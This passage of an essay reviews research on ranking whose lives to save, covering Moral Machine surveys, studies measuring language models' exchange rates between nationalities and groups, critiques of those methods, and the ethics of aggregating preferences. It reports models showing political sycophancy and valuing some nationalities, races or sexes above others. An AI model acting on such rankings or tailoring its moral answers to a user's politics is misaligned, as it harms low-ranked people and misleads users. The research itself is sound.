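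They also had the models answer in character. In one prompt they told the model that it was a conservative person, and in others that it was progressive, had a PhD or earned less than $10,000 a year. They described each persona in one sentence, then instructed the model to mirror that person's knowledge and abilities.

Political views had made little difference to how the website's human visitors answered, but they affected GPT-4o's answers more than any other part of the persona. With a conservative persona it favored higher-status characters, and with a progressive one it favored lower-status characters. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may be political sycophancy, in which the model adjusts its answers to match the politics in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 changed their answers under most personas, often shifting toward saving men over women, the old over the young and pets over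 humans.

All three models are now out of date, so their scores matter less than how easily one sentence changed them. None of the human groups that Kim and colleagues compared reversed any of the nine preferences. A model that ranks lives one way for conservatives and another for progressives may have no ranking of its own.

### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a model's own ranking by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed models two at a time. They told the model that the options "describe observations about the state of the world", asked which implied state it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question twenty times, ten in each order, because models sometimes favor one letter regardless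 of which option it labels.

They then gave every outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome over others. They used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, so that the better option usually wins but not always. If the averages for outcomes x and y are μx and μy, and σx and σy measure how much the utilities vary, the probability of choosing x is

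P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain point. When the averages are equal, the probability is one half.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model trades off the lives of Danes and Swedes. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the denominator equal 1. The table shows two comparisons and the gap in utility each implies.

| Comparison | Times the model chose the first option, out of 20 | Gap in utility |
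|---|---|---|
| Saving ten Swedes or one Swede | 17 | 1.04 |
| Saving one Dane or one Swede | 14 | 0.52 |

Only differences in utility matter, so the researcher can set the utility of saving one Swede at 0. Saving ten Swedes then has a utility of 1.04, and saving one Dane has a utility of 0.52. Mazeika and colleagues assume that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved, U(N) = a ln N + b. For the Swedes, b is 0 and a is 1.04 / ln 10, or about 0.45. The exchange rate is the number of Swedes for whom the utility of saving them equals the utility of saving one Dane. Solving 0.45 ln N = 0.52 gives about 3.2.

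The researcher would report that the model trades about three Swedes for one Dane, although it chose the Dane in only 14 of 20 direct comparisons. The rate also depends on how strongly the model prefers saving more people. If it had chosen ten Swedes over one Swede only 14 times out of 20, the same mild preference for Danes would have produced an exchange rate of 10. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between nationalities and a weak preference for saving more people.

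A real fit uses far more data. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of all 500 outcomes in their main set together from 8,965 pairs and checked the results on pairs they had left out.

### What the models chose

Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nigeria ranked first of the eleven countries they compared, and the United States ranked last. Pakistan, India, Brazil and China ranked above Japan, and four European countries ranked below it. Pirate Wires, an online publication, read the chart of these results as showing that the model valued Nigerians about twenty times as much as Americans. A blogger who later applied the method to race and sex found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that treated the groups roughly equally. The others put a much lower value on white people, on men or on both.

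These rankings put Nigerians above Americans, so they don't simply reproduce old prejudices. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the rankings come from the models' training text, because larger models have similar utilities even when different companies made them. Training text explains this similarity better than it explains the order of the countries.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. They suspected that a model's choices depend on the task it is doing, so they had the models make each choice while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task, and let them reason before answering. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven regions of the world. Each model made 122,500 choices.

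The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. The order of the outcomes about human life was less stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 and a correlation of 0.71 for the two tasks that differed most. Even 0.71 may overstate the stability, because a model that always ranked preventing a death above adding a year, and otherwise ordered the regions at random, would have a correlation of about 0.75. The models also differed a great deal. The lowest correlation between two tasks was 0.42 for a Qwen model and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

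Trhlik and colleagues also divided each outcome's utility by every other outcome's and checked how much the ratio changed between tasks. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. This suggests that figures like the trade between Americans and Japanese depend heavily on the setting, although the two can't be compared directly because these ratios are not numbers of lives. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

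Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), in *AI Values Dashboard*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ranked well-known people, companies and countries by asking each model whom it trusts more, whose growing influence it would welcome and, for people, "Who do you care about more?" They did not ask whose life the model would save. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the dashboard, drops refusals before it calculates the scores. A model that refused nine questions in ten could therefore still receive a ranking based on the remaining tenth, and that ranking would look as decisive as any other. The downloadable data record refusals but group them with ties.

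Neither of these 2026 studies let the models answer that two people or countries were equal, and apparently nobody has published a life-ranking test with that option for the leading models of late 2026. The studies show which way models lean when they have to choose, but not how often they would choose neither if allowed.

### Does the ranking exist before the question?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o on the same eleven countries with and without an equality option. On a four-point scale with no middle, the model had to lean toward saving people from one country or the other, and its answers formed a hierarchy. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. Bigman and Gray had found much the same when they asked people about men and women, although a few respondents still favored one sex.

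GPT-4o could still be biased. Companies train chatbots to avoid offensive answers, and "no preference" is the least offensive answer available. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may answer that it doesn't favor any country's people when asked directly. The five-point scale measures the model's stated preference, while the four-point scale shows how it breaks ties when "no preference" isn't an option.

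The order of the options can also affect the answer. GPT-4o always answered "A" when it had to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever of them was A. When Mazeika and colleagues changed the sum to $10,000 or $1,000, the model chose the more attractive option in either position. They conclude that always choosing A indicates indifference when the format doesn't allow for a tie, and they count such answers as one. They found that this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting a model's other choices.

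That is a reasonable reading of the choice between the car and the money, but a model can also favor a letter because it isn't responding to the question. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) tested small models on questions with a stereotyped answer, an answer against the stereotype and an answer of "unknown". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct picked the first answer to 3,037 of the 3,078 questions about nationality. Each kind of answer came first about equally often, so the model's choices split almost evenly between the three and it looked fair. Averaging over both orders would similarly make a model that always answers "A" appear to value all lives equally.

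Mazeika and colleagues' prompt is also ambiguous. It asks which *state of the world* the model would prefer, given an observation. If the observation is that ten Nigerians have recovered from a terminal illness, the model might infer that Nigeria has good hospitals and prefer that world for the sake of everyone who lives there, without valuing a Nigerian above an American. When a critic reworded the prompt to make clear that only one of the two outcomes could happen, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. In the same online discussion, one of the paper's authors said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

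Other tests have found little consistency. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave eight models trade-offs about matters that might concern an AI, such as shutdown, deletion and human oversight, and varied the stakes. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and topic showed a meaningfully coherent preference, and 26 showed no sign that the model was making trade-offs. The questions weren't about human lives, but the results are evidence against the idea that a model has a settled view of whatever a researcher asks about.

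### The case for a real tendency

Defenders of the method can reply that noise doesn't produce such orderly results. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to a program that answered "A" or "B" at random, the utilities predicted its other choices 50.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options "Red" and "Blue", or buried the questions in long software logs. These results would be very hard to explain if GPT-4o had no tendency to choose some outcomes over others.

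The largest models also chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, instead of being asked to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple programs, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome. In large models, the probes did almost as well as the utilities fitted to the answers. This suggests that something related to the preference is present before the model compares two options. But a probe can succeed by detecting anything correlated with the preference, such as a country's wealth, so this is weaker evidence that the model values the lives themselves differently.

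The tendencies are real, as the defenders say, but the critics have good reason to distrust the numbers. Tests that add typing errors or change the labels leave the question the same, so they couldn't have revealed the changes that Trhlik and colleagues found when they changed the task. There is good evidence that GPT-4o tended to choose against Americans when it had to answer Mazeika and colleagues' question with one letter, but much less that it would have let twenty Americans die to save one Nigerian. Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether a new task changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read.

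### Who could be harmed?

Answering questions about whose life to save might upset a person or change how he treats others. Most of that worry doesn't apply to a model. Asking it a question normally doesn't change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. If models have interests of their own, this kind of question seems unlikely to affect them more than the rest of their work does.

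On Anderson and Pildes's account, it is also harder to say that asking a model insults anyone, because the researcher usually asks to find out whether the model is biased. The model isn't in the position of the disabled doctor who fills in a survey and wonders what its author thinks of her. If a researcher asks GPT-4o to rank the lives of executives and homeless people and then deletes the answers, it is about as hard to name a victim as in the case of the student's website that nobody opened. Any harm has to come later, when someone reads the answers, talks to the model, trains another one or uses the results.

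**People who rank low.** A homeless man who reads that a model would save an executive before him has a reason to worry that he wouldn't have if a stranger on a website had said the same, because the model may also help decide whether he gets a flat or a hospital bed. His fear is mainly about what the model will do, so hiding the ranking from him would not make him safer. Publishing it could still hurt him by encouraging readers to look down on him, as publishing a survey might. A model's answers are weak evidence of what most people think, so they should affect readers' beliefs about social norms less than a survey would. But readers who assume that a computer is impartial might take its ranking more seriously than a poll.

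Rankings of models' preferences sometimes name real people, which the Moral Machine never did. Mazeika and colleagues' chart of whose wellbeing GPT-4o valued runs from Malala Yousafzai to Vladimir Putin, and the *AI Values Dashboard* ranks prominent people in technology, politics and the media. A person near the bottom can object that the published ranking singles him out. Public figures have to accept a good deal of this, and a ranking by trust is much like an approval poll. A published list of which private citizens a model would let die would be much harder to defend.

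**Users.** A chatbot might influence people who ask it for moral advice. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and two colleagues reported that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes argued against it. Its advice swayed readers even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that conversations with chatbots changed political opinions in experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. The Center for AI Safety cites 2026 research by Phan and colleagues on how models' hidden preferences can resurface as political manipulation.

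None of these experiments tested whether a model's ranking of lives makes users think less of the people ranked lowest. But they make it plausible that a model that confidently told users to save the executive would persuade some of them. This is a reason to worry about what chatbots tell the public, but not about researchers privately collecting thousands of one-letter answers. Those answers might help a company notice that its model ranks lives this way before users do.

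**Later models.** Companies train models on internet text, which may include articles about how earlier models ranked lives. A later model could learn from these articles that AI systems value Nigerians above Americans, and answer accordingly. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested a similar possibility in early 2026 by training models from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about AI behavior. Models behaved worse when trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

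Training a model on preference answers can also change it directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a simulated citizen panel's answers to about 10,000 comparisons. On questions it hadn't seen, its agreement with the panel's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But they trained the model on the answers deliberately and repeatedly, whereas one news story about GPT-4o would be a tiny part of a new model's training text. Tice and colleagues also added many documents, and none of them were about whose life to save. So this kind of harm is possible, but a single published ranking probably does very little, and later models might learn not to imitate the ranking from articles that condemn it. Some researchers already keep their real experiment questions out of training data by publishing different sample questions instead.

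### Survey answers as the right answers

Developers could do more harm by treating survey results as correct. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) criticizes researchers who use moral dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. It works well for tasks such as recognizing an apple in a photograph, because the picture either shows an apple or it doesn't. Developers who score a car's decisions against the Moral Machine's results are measuring agreement with the website's visitors. LaCroix objects that this uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts, and that treating the score as a measure of ethics is a category mistake.

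According to LaCroix, Awad said that the Moral Machine was meant only to describe people's preferences. But Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan also co-wrote a paper that proposed automating ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions, with Moral Machine data as the example. One could defend this as democratic, since following the majority may be fairer than following the programmer when reasonable people disagree and someone has to program the car. That defense is weak for social status, because most people chose to treat lives equally when given the option, and no majority could make it fair to kill someone for being homeless.

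The scoring method that Kim and colleagues used can penalize a model for ignoring personal traits. To compare a model with human visitors, they took the difference on each of the nine dimensions, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. A lower score means closer agreement. Suppose a model ignores age, status, fitness and sex but agrees exactly with the visitors on everything else. Using Awad and colleagues' figures for those four traits, its score is √(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²), or about 0.63. A model that copied all the visitors' preferences would score a perfect 0.

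The model that ignores personal traits would satisfy the German rule but score much lower on this measure of alignment with people. A developer who used the score as a target would have to teach the model to prefer executives. Kim and colleagues had a legitimate reason to measure agreement, but it would be a mistake to assume that more agreement is always better.

Another weakness of Mazeika and colleagues' citizen panel is that it was simulated. For each question, a language model played six people, each with an age, job and income from US census data and a randomly assigned political party. They present this as a first attempt, and a real citizens' assembly could give people time to discuss the question and change their minds. But Kim and colleagues found that political personas changed models' answers far more than politics changed people's. A simulated panel may therefore exaggerate the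 divisions between real voters, and a developer who trained a model to follow it would be deferring to another model's simulation of the public.

These harms come from acting on the answers rather than asking for them. A developer who learns that a model ranks executives higher can also treat this as a fault to correct.

### Looking for a hidden ranking

A model's hidden ranking can hurt people if the model helps to make decisions. Suppose a clinic asks a model to sort forty referral letters by urgency. The clinic needs an order, so the model can't reply that all the patients are equal. Two letters describe the same symptoms, but one mentions that the patient is homeless. If the model breaks such ties against homeless people, that patient may wait weeks longer than the other, even though nobody told the model to discriminate. Phan and colleagues give a similar reason for building their dashboard,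 saying that AI systems' values increasingly shape decisions in the economy, national security and science.

Forced-choice tests suit this purpose, as they suit the search for hidden bias in doctors. The clinic's model has to put someone first, so a test that forces it to choose is closer to its actual work than one that lets it answer "no preference". An auditor who relied on Khan and colleagues' five-point scale would have found no bias in GPT-4o.

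But sorting referral letters is also unlike answering a question about Danes and Swedes. Trhlik and colleagues found that a model can rank lives differently depending on whether it is writing a school essay or a video script, so a reassuring laboratory result is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a clinic. They mention research linking models' preferences to the advice the models give and the requests they refuse, but apparently nobody has shown that a model's exchange rates between lives predict how it treats patients or job applicants.

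Auditors can also look for bias without asking a model to rank lives. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested whether the ethnicity suggested by a name affects how 19 models label a text. With Arab names, every model's use of the label "hireable" shifted in the same direction, by 0.076 on average. The clinic could run the same kind of test by changing "homeless" to "retired teacher" in its own letters and checking whether the patient moves up the list. The clinic would learn more about his prospects from this test than from an exchange rate.

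The drawback is that an auditor has to decide beforehand which traits to change. Few people would have thought to check whether an American company's model was biased against Americans. Mazeika and colleagues found that tendency because they asked about many countries at once, and an auditor can now look for it in the model's actual work.

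## When asking is justified and how to ask

Showing that a survey does some harm doesn't show that nobody should run it. A dentist who drills a tooth hurts the patient and is usually right to do so. A question about whose life to save could upset a homeless respondent, or make some readers slightly more willing to show contempt, and still be worth asking. A harmless question could also be a waste of time.

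Anderson and Pildes would not accept that a survey's benefits can offset an insult, so a researcher would first have to make sure that her question isn't insulting. Whether or not she accepts that limit, the case for asking depends largely on what she wants the answers for.

### Describing, detecting and deciding

A psychologist who wants to describe attitudes to homeless people can ask whether respondents would mind a shelter on their street, without asking whom a car should hit. A dilemma would also show what people say when two lives conflict, but only if they can answer that status makes no difference. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, accept that the Moral Machine's data can serve as a summary of cultural preferences. The error is to derive morals from that summary, which is like arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people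 are honest. A psychologist who only describes attitudes doesn't make this error, but she still needs a reason to ask, because homeless people bear most of the burden of her survey while researchers and curious readers get most of the benefit. Her case is stronger if she expects to correct a false belief, as researchers in Riyadh did when they told men how many others supported women working.

Research that looks for discrimination is easier to justify, because the people it might insult are also the people it could help. It has to mention the trait being studied, such as homelessness, but it often doesn't have to ask anyone to compare people. A researcher can test doctors with altered referral letters, much as the clinic could test its AI model, and show each doctor only one version. No doctor has to say which of two people matters more, and few will guess the purpose. This design needs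 a larger sample, because doctors differ in how urgent they find the same letter. Forced choices are still useful when the real decision is itself a ranking, such as a ventilator list, or when an auditor doesn't yet know which biases an AI model has.

Officials who set policy have the best excuse for asking, because somebody has to decide who gets the kidney. But they don't strictly need the public's answers. Oregon, for example, kept ranking treatments after it dropped its survey. Officials can also ask about goals, such as helping the sickest first, without describing anyone. People ranked low stand to lose much more than in the other cases, because officials may act on the answers. Critics can also make the more basic objection that officials should not count such preferences at all.

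### Preferences that should not count

Anyone who makes policy by adding up satisfied preferences soon finds some that seem to deserve no weight. Goodin (2010) points out in *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in 1986, that someone who looks only at amounts of satisfaction can't tell the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging his sadism. Goodin proposes filtering preferences before adding them up, and refusing to count some kinds at all.

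The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed filtering out external preferences, which are preferences about how other people should be treated. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) repeats his example of a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favor the rule because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only the personal preference. Otherwise a person's prospects depend on other people's "respect or affection" for him as well as on their own needs. If a hospital counted external preferences, a homeless man could lose a ventilator because thousands of people who will never need one dislike homeless people.

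Giving such preferences less weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that staying in a town is worth 1,000 units of satisfaction to a homeless man, and that each of 2,000 residents would be one unit happier if he left. If officials count the residents' dislike in full, they should drive him out. If they count it at a tenth of its strength, he may stay, but only until more than 10,000 residents dislike him. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that preferences strong enough to justify persecution were fantasy. Chang replies that they needn't be strong if enough people hold them, and concludes that they must be given no weight.

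The economist John Harsanyi originally excluded a narrower set of preferences, those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that moral duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He also wanted to replace people's "manifest" preferences, which may come from mistakes or strong emotion, with the "true" preferences they would have if they knew all the facts and reasoned carefully. Chang adds that Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

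An official could not apply Harsanyi's filter to the Moral Machine's results, because the site recorded visitors' choices but not their reasons. Harsanyi would ignore one visitor's contempt for homeless men and correct another's vague, mistaken belief that executives create jobs, but both visitors click on the same picture. Dworkin saw the same difficulty with elections, where votes mix personal and external preferences, and he proposed protecting people with rights that a majority can't override. The German law that forbids cars to weigh personal characteristics works this way, as does the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984) that a state could not take a child from a white mother because she had married a black man. The judges wrote that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

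These ideas supply the best argument against asking the public to rank lives for policy. Officials must not count preferences about how other people should be treated, and people who rank strangers express almost entirely preferences of that kind. So officials have no legitimate use for the answers, and asking is not worth any harm it does.

Dworkin first said that counting external preferences would be "double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving them out is undercounting, since it denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Dworkin replied that the phrase had only summarized his argument, and gave a fuller one. He argued that a utilitarian, who gives everyone's preferences equal weight, can't be neutral about a Nazi's preference that Jews should get less of what they want, because the Nazi rejects the principle of equal weight.

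Chang accepts Dworkin's conclusion but thinks this reasoning rules out too much, because a utilitarian would also have to ignore everyone who holds another moral theory, including egalitarians. In surveys about driverless cars, for example, a respondent who wants the executive and the homeless man treated equally is also expressing a preference about other people. An official who disregards every external preference must disregard the large majority who asked for equal treatment along with the few who didn't. She would still have to treat the two men equally because it is right, but she couldn't cite the public's preference as a reason.

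The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested ignoring only external preferences that deny people's equal worth. This rule would keep the votes for equality and drop the votes for executives, but it can be hard to apply. Someone who would save a mother before a childless woman may sincerely insist that both lives are worth the same.

Other philosophers think that some external preferences are what matters. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines theories on which moral facts consist of what a community of idealized advisers would prefer, so finding out what is right requires combining the advisers' moral preferences. These theories give little support to website polls, because the visitors aren't idealized advisers, but they imply that a preference isn't worthless just because it concerns other people.

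The argument also assumes that officials can use answers only by counting them. But a respondent who says that children should come first because they have had the least life has given a reason, which an official can assess without counting how many people share it. Officials may also want to know how much resistance a rule will meet. And a question about age is partly personal, since a woman of 30 who supports priority for the young is also choosing how a hospital will treat her at 80. None of this justifies asking people to rank executives and homeless men, because few respondents expect to move from one group to the other and officials already know that they shouldn't act on contempt. The argument therefore succeeds against ranking by status or race for policy, but not against asking about age.

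### From answers to rules

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine to build a program that can choose whom a car should hit. They described each outcome by 23 numbers: the victims' position, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of the twenty characters, and how many there were in all. They then estimated how much weight each visitor gave to each number. If a visitor's weights were 3 for saving a girl and 1 for saving an elderly man, the program would predict that the visitor would usually save one girl over two elderly men. Finally, they averaged everyone's weights into a single model, because a car in an emergency has no time to run a million separate ones.

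The averaged weights picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% of the time with ten, so little was lost in the averaging. The figures don't measure how well the models matched the visitors, who had each answered only about 14 questions, or whether the choices were right.

Noothigattu and colleagues meant the program only for cases that engineering and law had left unresolved. They also wondered whether gender and profession should help determine who lives, and called adding ethical and legal principles the most important next step. That step would remove most of what the program had learned, because without age, sex, fitness and status, the twenty characters would differ only in being people, dogs or cats.

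Averaging can also give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed for a population with two camps in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. Suppose 75 people in a town of 100 care only about saving more lives, and the other 25 care only about saving younger ones. The average weights are 0.75 for numbers and 0.25 for youth. The camps disagree when the larger group of victims is also the older one. The 25 get their way only if the gap in youth is more than three times the gap in numbers, measured on a common scale. If every mix of gaps is equally likely, as Feffer and colleagues assume, this happens in about 20% of disputes, although the minority makes up 25% of the town.

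The minority does worse as the camps move further apart. The table applies the same formula to a minority of 25%.

| Dilemmas on which the two camps disagree | Disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 17% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 20.5% |
| 83% | 8.8% |

When a majority and a minority want nearly opposite things, most of the minority's weight in the average only cancels part of the majority's. This makes the average smaller but barely changes its direction, and only the direction determines who lives.

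People can also exaggerate. If the 75 claim to be slightly against saving the young, with a weight of −0.33, their answers cancel the minority's weight for youth, and the average depends only on the number of lives. Feffer and colleagues prove that when neither camp could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, and few would have known how others were answering. People who answer an official consultation might have a reason to exaggerate and a good idea of public opinion.

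An ordinary vote on each dilemma would be worse than averaging for the 25 residents in the minority, because it would give them nothing. Picking one resident at random and using that person's weights would give the minority a 25% chance of having its weights used and leave nobody a reason to lie, but most people would hate to settle a question of life and death by lottery. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula is enough and want people who disagree to discuss the matter. No formula would do much for homeless people. Even if all of them wanted cars to ignore status, they would be too few to change an average much, so protecting them requires deciding beforehand which traits may count.

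### Designing the survey

Researchers have tested an equality option more than any other safeguard. It suits policy surveys better than searches for hidden bias, and the researcher should say what equal treatment would involve, such as staying on course or drawing lots. But the tests measured only how people answered, and apparently nobody has checked whether the option makes the question less insulting to the people it compares.

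Asking about policies avoids putting two victims side by side, but respondents may still rank lives, as they did in Bigman and Gray's forced-choice questionnaire. Policy wording can also hide who loses. The neutral-sounding rule "Give priority to patients who will live longest" would put many old and disabled people last. Stating this in the question is more honest, but it brings back some of the discomfort that the wording was meant to avoid.

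A researcher can prevent even more harm by leaving out traits that nobody could lawfully or decently use. The US transplant network didn't ask the public whether executives should get lungs first, and lost nothing by omitting the question. The Moral Machine's creators left out race. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that this was itself an ethical choice, and that it produced results that were neither an accurate picture of the culture nor ethically sound. They are right that it was an ethical choice, but it was a good one, and it's odd that the creators didn't leave out homelessness too. The objection is stronger against a researcher who is looking for prejudice, because she can't detect prejudice about a trait she has omitted.

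Discussing a question before answering it gives people time to notice that they are relying on a stereotype. The discussions among patients in York are encouraging evidence, but the sample was small. Meetings are also expensive, confident speakers can dominate them, and a homeless participant would have to listen to strangers debate whether he deserved a bed.

It may be better to involve the people being ranked before anyone writes the questions. Roughly one American in 450 is homeless on a given night, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about two homeless people, even if interviewers could reach them. That is too few to affect the results, but even two people on the design team can point out that a comparison is degrading or useless. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project that partly did this. A Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food asked a few dozen donors, recipients,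 volunteers and employees to compare organizations that might receive a delivery. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The project shows that people with a stake in a decision will take trouble over it, but not that they found the questions less offensive. Choosing between food pantries is also much easier than choosing between patients.

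After the last dilemma, a website could easily debrief visitors by telling them that its creators don't think executives matter more, and that most people want cars to ignore status when given that option. A debriefing can't help people who close the page early, and it may not fully undo an impression. In a well-known 1975 experiment, Lee Ross and two colleagues gave students false scores on a test of judgment, then told them the scores were fake. The students still relied partly on those scores when rating their own ability. Nobody seems to have tested a debriefing after asking people to rank lives.

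Readers who never took the survey depend on how researchers report it. A press release could open with the share of people who chose equal treatment, and explain that a forced choice shows which way people lean, not what they want. The experiments on stereotyping suggest that this emphasis matters. But researchers can't control headlines, and "Most people want equal treatment" will attract fewer readers than a ranking of who deserves to live. An experiment on newspaper readers could test whether careful wording would protect anyone's standing.

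Review boards mainly protect a study's participants, and a homeless man who reads about the results isn't one. American rules tell boards not to treat the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as a risk of the research. That restriction makes sense because a board that could block any study with unwelcome implications would block some valuable ones, including studies that expose discrimination. A milder reform would leave the decision with the researcher but require her to write a page for the board on which groups might rank low, why she is including each trait, and how she will report the results. The Moral Machine's creators, for example, would have had to explain how they expected anyone to use a comparison between an executive and a homeless man. The reform's effect on surveys that rank lives is untested, but the page would take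 little more than an afternoon to write.
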